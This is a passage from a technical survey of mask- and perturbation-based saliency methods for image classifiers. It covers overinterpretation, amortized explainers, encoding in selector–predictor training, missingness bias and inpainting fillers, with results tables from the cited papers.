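In photographs, the subsets often look like random specks. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) ran the search on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 out of 1,024, were enough for 99% confidence. With only the best 5% of pixels kept in each test picture, a ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for intact pictures, and its average confidence rose slightly. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

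Four people saw 100 of these reduced pictures and classified 19.2% correctly, compared with 68.2% when half the pixels were visible. Human minimal images, by contrast, are fragments that people can still recognise.

The original search would need about 4 billion model calls for one ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose 100 pixels to hide at each step. Inception v3 still reached at least 90% confidence with an average of 9.14% of the pixels visible. These pixels were often near the edges of the picture. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

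Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a category in pixels that mean nothing to people. They regard it as a fact about the networks and their training data. The main support comes from training new networks on nothing but the reduced pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the training and test pictures had the same kind of reduction:

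| Visible pixels | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Selected (5% or 10%) | 95.0 | 71.4 |
| Random (5% or 10%) | 51.3 | 64.5 |

On this reading, the specks contain real statistical patterns that hold for new pictures too. The search found meaningful patterns in the DNA experiments, which also suggests that the search is not the problem.

The alternative is that the specks are adversarial masks. A search over 1,024 pixels can find a combination that happens to excite one particular network. It can do this with the help of *introduced evidence*, which is information that comes from the filler or the shape of the mask rather than from the original picture. The visible pixels keep their original colours, but black or average-coloured pixels surround them. The best evidence for this reading is that another ResNet18, trained in the same way from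 different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first network's reduced pictures correctly.

The retraining results are also less decisive than they seem, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the answer. The search didn't use the correct label, but it selected pixels to support the first network's prediction. A ResNet20 trained on a ResNet18's selections reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for one trained on intact pictures. Removing 95% of the pixels should not make a network more accurate, so the selections probably contained information about the more accurate ResNet18's predictions. On ImageNet, random pixels also preserve much of the accuracy, and top-five accuracy was higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

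Networks trained on the selected CIFAR-10 pixels were only 21% to 42% accurate on intact pictures. Carter and colleagues explain that intact pictures are very unlike anything these networks had seen. That is reasonable, but by the same argument, pictures reduced to the selected pixels are very unlike anything a normal network has seen.

The pattern near the edges of ImageNet pictures may partly reflect the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search produced subsets concentrated near the edges, while the original search on the same kind of network did not, although both searches found sufficient subsets.

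Both readings are probably right about different things. The networks do give confident answers to pictures that people can't recognise, whatever the flaws in the search, but they may not rely on the same pixels when the whole picture is visible. One result suggests that the problem extends beyond masked pictures. When Carter and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the sufficient subsets became larger, and a ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures rose from 75.1% to 80.4%.

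A smooth mask over a dog's face can show that the face is enough for the network's prediction, but it can't rule out that a few dozen scattered pixels would also be enough. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour the explanations people expect may lead users to believe that a network works as intended when it doesn't.

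## Networks trained to predict the mask

The searches in the last two sections start over for every picture, and the result for one does not speed up the next. An *amortized explainer* is a second network trained on many pictures to predict a mask, so it can produce one for a new picture in a single pass. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once.

The faster methods can lose some accuracy. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods of estimating Shapley values on a dataset with 13 features. A sampling method with 4,000 permutations took 0.99 seconds per input and had an error of 0.0021. An amortized method took 0.00015 seconds per input and had an error of 0.007. The paper attributes such losses to the explainer learning the general pattern of explanations instead of fitting each input.

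### Dabkowski and Gal's masking network

At about the same time as Fong and Vedaldi developed their optimised masks, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) developed an amortized explainer in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They call the region that a preservation mask shows the *smallest sufficient region*, and the region that a deletion mask hides the *smallest destroying region*. In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region was a small area containing parts of one seal's face, and the classifier was still over 90% confident when given only that area. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for all the seals.

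They wanted a single mask M that does both jobs, so they trained the explainer to minimise a sum of four terms:

λ₁ · (total variation of M) + λ₂ · (average of M) − log f(picture showing M) + λ₃ · f(picture hiding M)^λ₄

The first term keeps the mask smooth and the second keeps it small. The third rewards a high score f when only the marked region is visible, and the fourth penalises any score that remains when that region is hidden. As with iGOS++, the last two terms together favour masks that cover all the redundant evidence.

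Because the exponent λ₄ is set to 0.3, reducing the remaining probability still lowers the fourth term noticeably when that probability is already low. With λ₃ = 5, a reduction from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the term by about 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

The published values of the other two weights are λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 10⁻³. The average of a mask is at most 1, so with these values the explainer could show the whole picture for a penalty of only 0.001. The two values may be swapped in the paper. A later study with similar penalties, described below, used weights of 1 to 15 for size and usually 0.001 for smoothness.

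The explainer is a *U-Net*, an architecture that reduces a picture to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again, using detail from the earlier stages to sharpen the result. For the first half, Dabkowski and Gal used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and kept its weights fixed. The user also supplies a category s, the *class selector*. At each position of the coarse grid, the explainer multiplies the features X by a number between 0 and 1:

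filtered features = X · σ(X·C_s)

Here C_s is a vector that the explainer learns for the category, and σ is the logistic function. If the user asks for "cat", this weakens the features at positions that don't match "cat", and the later stages determine the outline.

When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct category during training, the explainer marked the dominant object without using the category selector. They therefore supplied a wrong category 30% of the time and applied only the size penalty in those cases. The best output for a wrong category was then an empty mask, so the explainer had to use the selector to do well.

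This solution can make a classifier's mistakes harder to understand, because the photograph's label determines which categories count as wrong, regardless of the classifier's output. If the classifier gives a photograph labelled "sheep" a high score for "cow", as in the RISE example, the explainer still learns to return an empty mask for "cow".

The explainer could also adapt to a particular filler, for example by learning which blacked-out shapes confuse the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal therefore varied the filler, using a strongly blurred copy of the picture in half the cases and a random colour with added noise in the others. They report that this greatly improved the masks. They also expected adversarial masks to be rarer than when a mask is optimised for one picture, because a single network has to find patterns that work for many pictures.

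They trained separate explainers for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each on 250,000 photographs. An explainer could process more than 100 pictures a second on a standard graphics processor. To test localisation, they drew the tightest box around each mask and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with the human-drawn one. The error rate was lowest for ResNet-50, at 36.7%. For GoogLeNet it was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box always placed in the centre. A VGG network trained on human-drawn boxes had an error rate of 34.3%.

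They also cropped the picture to the box, enlarged the crop to the full input size and calculated

log(area of the crop, or 0.05 if smaller) − log(probability of the category)

Lower values are better because they mean a small crop keeps a high probability. The explainer's boxes scored 0.318, close to the 0.284 for human-drawn boxes, while the best competing method scored 0.415. This test uses the classifier's response, so it is somewhat more informative about the classifier than overlap with a human-drawn box. An explainer that simply outlines the labelled object would still do well on both tests.

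### Which components matter

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) changed one part of such a system at a time. Their explainer takes as input the internal activations of the ResNet-50 it explains, but no category. They tested it with a fixed classifier and with one that keeps training on masked pictures. In the second version, which follows an idea by Zolna, Geras and Cho, the explainer trains against a pool of 30 earlier states of the classifier, so a pattern that fools only one of them is of little use.

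The table gives localisation errors in percent. The final three rows use both objectives:

| Explainer | Fixed classifier | Changing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Both objectives | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Reading only the last two stages | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Reading only the first stage | 48.2 | 71.9 |
| Reading the last two stages, blur as filler | 36.2 | 34.2 |

The mask network is trained to keep the classification correct when only the marked region is visible, and to make the classifier as uncertain as possible when that region is hidden. Using both objectives helped, especially with a fixed classifier. Filling the hidden areas with blur or generated content did not improve localisation, and neither did forcing the mask to be strictly on or off.

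Letting the classifier change produced the largest single improvement, lowering the error on the official ImageNet validation set from 39.7% with a fixed classifier to 35.8%. But as Phang and colleagues point out, a mask made for a changing classifier is meant to cover all the regions that any such classifier might use, and may be inadequate for explaining a specific one. Explaining a particular network therefore requires the fixed-classifier version, despite its higher error.

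The explainer needed very little training data. With ten photographs per category and a short training run, the changing-classifier version had an error of 38.5%, 0.7 percentage points worse than the same short run on all the data. The explainer is a convolutional network with only two layers, so the classifier must already do most of the object localization.

### One mask for each category

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer that outputs a separate mask for every category in one pass. During training, the method merges the masks for categories in the photograph by taking the highest value at each pixel. Masks for absent categories should be empty. The classifier is fixed, and the objectives are much the same as those of Phang and colleagues. The size penalty extends the sorted-values method of extremal perturbation from one target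 area to a permitted range of areas.

To test whether the masks were specific, they showed the classifier only the part of each cat photograph inside the cat mask or the dog mask, and recorded the probability of "cat". That probability averaged 72.8% for the intact photographs.

| Source of the masks | Cat mask | Dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 |
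| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Same network, Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 72.6 | 59.2 |

The new explainer's results are clearly the most specific. But a photograph without a dog should have an almost empty dog mask, and hiding nearly the whole photograph would by itself bring the probability close to the 5% expected from guessing among 20 categories. The test's fixed cutoffs also put RISE at a disadvantage, because irrelevant regions in a RISE map have values well above zero.

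Some of the masks revealed possible faults in the classifier. For photographs of trains, the marked region included the tracks. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to use the tracks because they appear in most training photographs of trains. However, when they compared the masks for a ResNet-50 with human outlines on COCO photographs, an average of 65.3% of the pixels agreed, less than the 70.4% for a completely empty mask.

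Like Dabkowski and Gal, they used the photographs' labels to decide which masks should be filled. They considered using the classifier's own predictions instead, which they thought might be better if the classifier made many false positives on the training photographs. If a classifier makes few, the choice between labels and predictions hardly affects training, but using labels leaves the explainer largely untrained to explain mistakes.

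### When the mask carries the answer

An explainer that sees the whole input can do some of the prediction itself. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) trained an explainer for a frozen network that predicts how soluble a molecule is. The prediction error was slightly lower with the masked input (0.831) than with the original (0.846). This could be chance, since the dataset had only 1,128 molecules, or the explainer, a 20-layer network trained on the correct answers, may have been improving the input. Its mask values had no upper limit, so it could amplify parts of the input as well as hide them.

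The risk is much greater if the network that receives the masked input is not frozen. L2X, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, and INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), train two networks together. A *selector* sees the whole input and chooses some features. A *predictor* sees only those features and predicts the answer. The reason for training a new predictor is that the original model has never encountered masked inputs. In INVASE, the two networks maximise the average of

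log(probability the predictor gives to the correct answer) − λ · (number of selected features)

L2X drops the penalty and lets the user fix the number of features.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels. The predictor was still correct 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in the position of the pixel. For example, it could select one particular pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 7, and the predictor would only have to learn which position stood for which digit.

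The same could happen with the four-cell picture. The selector could show only the empty cell D whenever the picture contains a sheep, and nothing otherwise. The predictor would always be right, but the map would mark a cell that contains no sheep.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such a code is optimal for the training objective. Suppose the input has at least K features and fully determines which of K classes is correct. To identify the class, the selector must transmit log₂ K bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten digits. Selecting one of 784 pixels, or none, allows 785 messages, or about 9.6 bits. One pixel is therefore enough for perfect accuracy, and since the penalty rises with the number of features selected, the optimal selector never selects more than one, whatever the input contains.

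A second lemma extends this to uncertain answers. With up to two pixels there are 307,721 possible selections, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities, so the predictor would never need to use the pixels' values.

### Features that decide which others matter

Joint training can also leave out features that matter for every input. In one synthetic dataset that Jethani and colleagues used, each example has 11 features. If the eleventh is negative, the answer depends on the first two; otherwise, it depends on the third to the sixth. The eleventh is a *control flow feature*, which only determines which other features are relevant.

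A selector can show the first two features when the eleventh is negative and the other four when it isn't. The predictor can then infer which rule applies from which features are visible, so selecting the eleventh would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For patients with chest pain, cardiac imaging might be the best guide to the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray might be better if it is normal. A selector that chose the right scan for each patient could leave troponin out, even though it influences every prediction.

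On three such datasets, L2X and INVASE selected the control flow feature in 24% to 62% of cases, although in theory they should never have selected it. Jethani and colleagues explain that INVASE had not reached its optimum, while L2X was sometimes allowed more selections than it needed.

### Training the predictor on random masks

*EVAL-X* is a predictor trained on masks that show each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, so that it can't learn anything from a selector's choices. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the predictor can learn only from the visible values. Anyone can use it to check another method's selections. *REAL-X* is an explainer whose selector adapts to such a predictor during training, while the predictor never trains on the selector's masks.

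The results for handwritten digits, in percent correct, show how much of each method's accuracy depended on a code:

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |

BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains both networks together. It performs poorly, so REAL-X probably succeeds because of separate training rather than a better optimiser. L2X does little better than guessing. The one-pixel limit came from a rule applied to every method, which chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of a model using the whole picture. L2X may produce less extreme codes when allowed more pixels.

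REAL-X also selected the control flow feature every time on the synthetic data, but up to 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant features, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. The chest X-ray task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about equal numbers of each. The accuracy of L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. The ranking shows that the selections were medically sensible, but it does not show whether a model relied on them.

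With large inputs, EVAL-X's predictor practically never trains on masks that show only a few features. A random mask over 784 pixels, for example, shows 392 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor's result for a single pixel is an extrapolation. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of 11 features, and found only slight underestimates. That check is weak evidence about images, because with 11 features every subset appears regularly in training.

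In 2024, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath gave a general definition of *encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which features were selected helps to predict the answer, even when their values are already known. This definition covers both the single pixel and the missing control flow feature. They also proved that EVAL-X does not always rank explanations that encode below those that don't.

### Which designs are exposed

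L2X and INVASE are fully vulnerable to encoding because their predictors learn from the selector's masks. The methods of Dabkowski and Gal and of Stalder and colleagues use a frozen classifier, which can't learn a new code. But the explainer can still produce adversarial masks that exploit the classifier's existing responses to unusual inputs. Smooth masks and random fillers make such masks less likely.

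The changing classifier in the study by Phang and colleagues is an intermediate case. It trains on the explainer's masks, so it could learn to read the class from a code in them, though using a pool of 30 earlier classifier states makes a stable code harder to establish. But when Phang and colleagues removed the marked pixels and trained new classifiers on what remained, accuracy fell steeply, so the shape of the holes evidently did not reveal the class.

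An explainer can also avoid the problem by predicting the effects of removing features instead of choosing a mask. CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) hides each feature of a training example in turn and records how much the original model's error increases. The explainer learns to predict these increases, scaled to add up to 1. No predictor uses the explainer's output, so that output can't serve as a code. The maps have the same limits as one-at-a-time occlusion, and because they measure error, they explain the correctness of a prediction rather than its score.

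FastSHAP (2022) trains an explainer to output Shapley values without calculating any in advance. It shows random sets of features to a model trained to handle missing features, and adjusts the explainer until its values for the visible features add up to the change in score those features produce. ViT-Shapley applies the same approach to vision transformers. Because the sets are random, the explainer cannot encode a prediction in the choice of features, but the resulting maps are as ambiguous as any other Shapley values.

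### Training on the deletion and insertion scores

If researchers judge maps by their deletion and insertion scores, an explainer could learn to optimise those scores directly. The difficulty is that both depend on the order of the pixels. A tiny change in the map usually leaves the order as it was and occasionally makes two pixels swap places, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, solve this with a "soft" ranking, in which a region can be partly in first place and partly in second. Their method, AHA, works as follows:

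1. Divide the map into a grid of K regions and average the values in each, which gives a₁ to a_K.
2. Compare each value with K evenly spaced targets, from p₁ = 1 for first place to p_K = 1/K for last. The match between region i and place j is −(aᵢ − pⱼ)², plus some random noise.
3. Turn the matches into positive numbers and rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table until each adds up to 1. Every entry is now a region's share of a place.
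4. Add up each region's shares of the first k places. The result is a soft mask of the top k regions.

If two regions tie for first place, the mask for k = 1 covers each of them halfway. The explainer can then improve the scores by moving the two values apart. Training minimises the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks. To save model calls, training uses 16 values of k per picture. The grid varies at random between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 regions, partly to prevent the explainer from exploiting patterns of single pixels.

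The user can also refine the explainer on a new picture with a few more training steps. The results are for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| Transformer Input Sampling | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
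| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |

MDA optimises the same two measures, insertion and deletion, separately for each picture, but works with whole patches of the transformer's input. A single pass of AHA matches MDA's insertion score and beats its deletion score in about a thousandth of the time. The comparison with Transformer Input Sampling is less informative, because AHA trains on these measures and Transformer Input Sampling doesn't optimise them. Among four methods, AHA came first on one other measure and second on another, so its advantage does not depend entirely on its training objective.

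Training AHA took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that, with training time included, AHA becomes faster than MDA after about 1,190 maps and faster than Transformer Input Sampling after about 14,000. They count elapsed time, but they timed the maps on only one processor, so counting processor hours would make both figures roughly four times as high. Every new classifier also needs its own explainer.

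### The explainer's own knowledge of objects

An explainer with pretrained features can locate a dog in an image without using the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal used the same pretrained ResNet-50 in all their ImageNet explainers, including the one for AlexNet. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, either because those classifiers rely on the same evidence or because the explainers' shared features produced the same outlines. The masks for AlexNet were larger, so the classifier had at least some influence.

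Dabkowski and Gal acknowledged that an explainer might have its own biases. They trained one from random starting weights on CIFAR-10 and found the masks easy to interpret. This shows that an explainer can produce sensible masks without pretraining, but it doesn't rule out that pretraining affects the masks. Stalder and colleagues avoided any such effect by training their explainer from scratch. But an explainer trained this way on thousands of labelled photographs can still learn what a cat looks like and mark the whole animal, even though the classifier may need only its ears.

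The question matters more for AHA, whose explainer builds on DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained on other data. Its maps follow the edges of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues present as an advantage over maps made of patches. But the smallest regions that AHA hides during training are eight pixels wide. Shifting the grid provides some finer information, but much of the detail in the outlines probably comes from DINOv3, so a sharp edge in the map is weak evidence that the classifier uses that edge.

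In one experiment, they retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it learned to use the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier then marked ordinary features of the sunglasses category and missed the circle. In a single pass, an AHA explainer receives only the picture and the category, so it had no information about the retraining. With up to five refinement steps, which run the altered classifier, the map shifted towards the circle. The experiment does not show whether an explainer trained on the altered classifier would have marked the circle in a single pass.

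The explainers of Phang and colleagues and of Phillips and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem because they take the classifier's activations as input, and these change when the classifier changes. The two-layer explainer also has little capacity to learn about objects independently, so the fixed-classifier version is probably the easiest of these designs to interpret, despite its worse localisation.

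Users can test any learned mask by running the classifier twice, once with only the marked region visible and once with that region hidden. If the score stays high in the first run and falls sharply in the second, the classifier's response supports the mask, at least for the filler used to replace the hidden pixels. If the mask fails either test, they can refine the explainer on that image or optimise a mask from scratch.

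## Errors caused by unnatural masked images

Masking an image is informative only if the classifier responds sensibly to masked images. When the score drops, the mask may have hidden evidence, or the classifier may have reacted to an image unlike anything in its training data, and the size of the drop isn't enough to tell which happened.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example in which a ResNet-50 assigned the category "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while covering patches of the background instead, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken literally, these results would mean that the background mattered more than the car. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026)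 describes a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after black patches covered irrelevant parts of it and left the tumour visible.

The unnatural look of a masked image does little harm if it lowers the score equally wherever the mask lies, because every region's importance then rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. It does more harm if the drop depends on the mask's shape or position. The drop can also leave the score so close to zero that hiding real evidence can't lower it much further.

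### What each filler leaves behind and adds

Dabkowski and Gal warned that every common way of hiding part of a picture can add evidence that the original did not contain. For example, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the score for animals often photographed on grass, such as giraffes.

A grey fill doesn't suggest grass, but the border of the visible area can still form a meaningful shape. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon", since balloons can have pictures printed on them. On microscope slides, black or single-colour patches don't resemble real tissue, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that they distort the attribution maps.

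Noise destroys the hidden content but adds a fine texture that natural photographs lack. Blur adds little, but it barely alters smooth scenes such as a seashore. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average probability of the correct category was still 0.32. So for many pictures, no deletion mask that uses this blur can bring the score close to zero.

An *inpainter*, a generative model that fills gaps in pictures, produces more natural content, but that content may include what the mask was supposed to hide. When the window covered part of the freight car, the inpainter filled in the hidden part of the car.

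Agarwal and Nguyen compared the fillers on 1,000 photographs of birds. They filled the outline of each bird in four ways and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the results:

| Filler in place of the bird | Classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (intact photograph) | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 |
| Noise | 4.4 |

They concluded that inpainting removes evidence more effectively than blur or grey. By that reasoning, noise would be the best filler. But noise may also stop the classifier from using helpful clues in the background, so a low rate can mean either that the filler removed the evidence thoroughly or that it interfered with those clues.

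In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, which should leave most of the evidence in place. This helps to distinguish the effect of an unnatural image from the effect of lost evidence. The probability of the correct category stayed much higher when two generative models filled the hidden pixels than when the filler was the average colour, blur or noise. A good filler should give a low probability when the whole object is hidden and a high one when most of it remains, and only generated content did well on both tests.

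### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the side effects of masking, which they named *missingness bias*, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

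When half of each image was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The ResNet classified masked versions of a flatworm photograph as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

Wrong predictions alone would not show that the masking itself misleads a model, because half a photograph may not contain enough evidence. However, the ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. The researchers then used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure how closely each new prediction was related to the original one. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. When the transformer's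 prediction changed, the new category was usually still related to the original one.

The bias also appeared in VGG-16, Inception and two other ResNets, and filling the patches with average or random colours gave much the same results. It was weaker with very large patches and with blur, but the blur result is hard to interpret because blurred patches still contain some of the evidence.

Agarwal and Nguyen observed the same drift in LIME's masked images. They ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked copies of each. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of the copies to three of its 1,000 categories: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. When they filled the masked regions by inpainting instead of with grey, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the categories.

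Sridhar and colleagues express the bias as a single number. If p is the share of intact pictures for which a category is the top answer, and q is its share for masked pictures, then

missingness bias = Σ q · ln(q/p)

with the sum running over the categories. If a network calls half of the intact scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of wrong changes in each direction. It can also count correct behaviour as bias, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask hides the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked. The drift towards "healthy" persisted.

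### Dropping tokens

The attention layers of a vision transformer accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete the tokens of hidden patches before the first one. The remaining tokens still encode the positions of their patches, and the hidden patches need no filler.

Much of ViT-S's advantage over the ResNet came from the transformer itself, and dropping tokens explains only part of it. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for both networks, ViT-S still showed much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping tokens reduced its bias further.

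An incomplete set of tokens isn't a natural input either, because an ordinary vision transformer always receives the full set during training. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, but supports this only with examples of masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. Results from tabular data are a reason for caution. On two medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found more bias when the tree-based program XGBoost handled missing values directly than when they filled the gaps with averages.

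### Effects on explanations

Jain and colleagues tested how the bias affects saliency maps by running LIME with eight filler colours and comparing the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, two maps of the same photograph agreed barely more than random maps would. The colours were extreme, with red, green and blue each either off or at full strength, so maps made with more usual fillers might agree better. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were accurate.

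The researchers also removed the patches that a map ranked highest and recorded how often the network's answer changed. They compared the network's own LIME map with one from another network of the same design, one from the other type of network, and a random map. For ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest by its own map changed the answers fastest. For the ResNet-50, the answers changed at about the same rate with all four maps, and optimised masks in the style of Fong and Vedaldi also did no better than random.

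The ResNet's LIME maps may have been useful despite the test result. The test itself blacks out patches, which changes the ResNet's predictions whatever the patches contain, so a good map might score no better than a random one.

In a more practical experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether each network still detected the same other objects. The ResNet's predictions changed more than the transformer's. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to losing the person, because a tennis player is good evidence for a racket. Without knowing how much the networks rely on such context, we can't tell what share of the changes the black patches caused.

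### Generated fillers: FIDO

FIDO, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, searches for a mask while an inpainter fills the hidden areas. It learns a probability θ for each pixel, which is the chance that the pixel stays visible:

1. Set every θ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of on-off masks from these probabilities.
3. Fill the hidden pixels of each masked picture with generated content and run the classifier.
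4. Adjust θ to increase the log-odds of the category and reduce the number of visible pixels, then repeat for 300 batches.

The final values of θ form the saliency map. The program minimises the average of

−(log-odds of the category) + λ · (number of visible pixels)

(The paper prints the size penalty the other way round, which does not fit its definition of the mask.) This is a preservation objective. Chang and colleagues also tried deletion but found that it produced more artifacts. They suspect deletion is too easy because raising the probability of any of the other 999 categories lowers the score.

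They tested six fillers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The crop score is Dabkowski and Gal's measure, which rewards small crops that keep a high probability. Lower is better in both columns:

| Filler used by FIDO | Crop score | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1 |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6 |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8 |
| Average of visible pixels nearby | 0.543 | 46.7 |
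| Variational autoencoder, a generative model | 0.433 | 50.2 |
| CA-GAN, a stronger inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0 |

CA-GAN produced by far the best crop score, ahead of Dabkowski and Gal's explainer (0.076) and human-drawn boxes (0.392). Cropping requires no filler, so the inpainter had no built-in advantage. CA-GAN's localisation error was the worst of the six, and a box always placed in the centre had a lower error, 46.9%. Chang and colleagues had not expected good localisation, because FIDO marks small decisive areas, sometimes outside the object. In a photograph of a fish, it marked part of the surrounding net.

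Adding the inpainter to the 2017 optimisation was not enough to match full FIDO. On 1,000 photographs, the combination's best crop score was 0.535, compared with −0.092 for full FIDO (lower is better). The 2017 masks contain partly visible pixels, but an inpainter requires each pixel to be marked as either present or missing, so the researchers had to impose a cutoff, and the results depended heavily on its value.

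Agarwal and Nguyen found a more serious problem with FIDO's preservation objective. The inpainter often has to generate a background from little more than the object, which it was not trained to do. When they tried this with birds, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. These additions are evidence for "bird" and could make a small visible region seem more sufficient than it is. FIDO's good crop scores suggest that its regions are informative even without these additions.

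### Inpainting in three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used inpainting to remove objects and leave the background. They added it to the sliding window, LIME and a simplified form of meaningful perturbation, which they called MP2. MP2 has no penalties on size or roughness. It starts with everything visible and hides more of the picture step by step until the probability reaches the level of guessing. The results are for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and lower is better throughout:

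| Method | Localisation error (%), usual filler | Localisation error (%), inpainting | Deletion, usual filler | Deletion, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 41.9 | 38.95 | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 26.55 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.03 | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting improved every result, even though the deletion test fills removed areas with grey and so does not favour it. The gains in localisation were small, especially for MP2. Simplifying the original meaningful perturbation had helped much more, reducing its error from 29.35% to 24.4%. Inpainting didn't help the original version in preliminary tests, and it left LIME's crop score about the same. The paper also claims that MP2 with inpainting had the best deletion score of all the methods, but LIME with inpainting scored better in the paper's reported results.

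When a 53-pixel window lay entirely outside the box around the object, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. The grey square itself probably caused most of the difference, though the inpainter may also have restored some useful background.

Like conditional sampling, inpainting understates the classifier's reliance on regions that are easy to predict from their surroundings. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their explanations can't exceed that of the generative model.

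### Training the network on masked pictures

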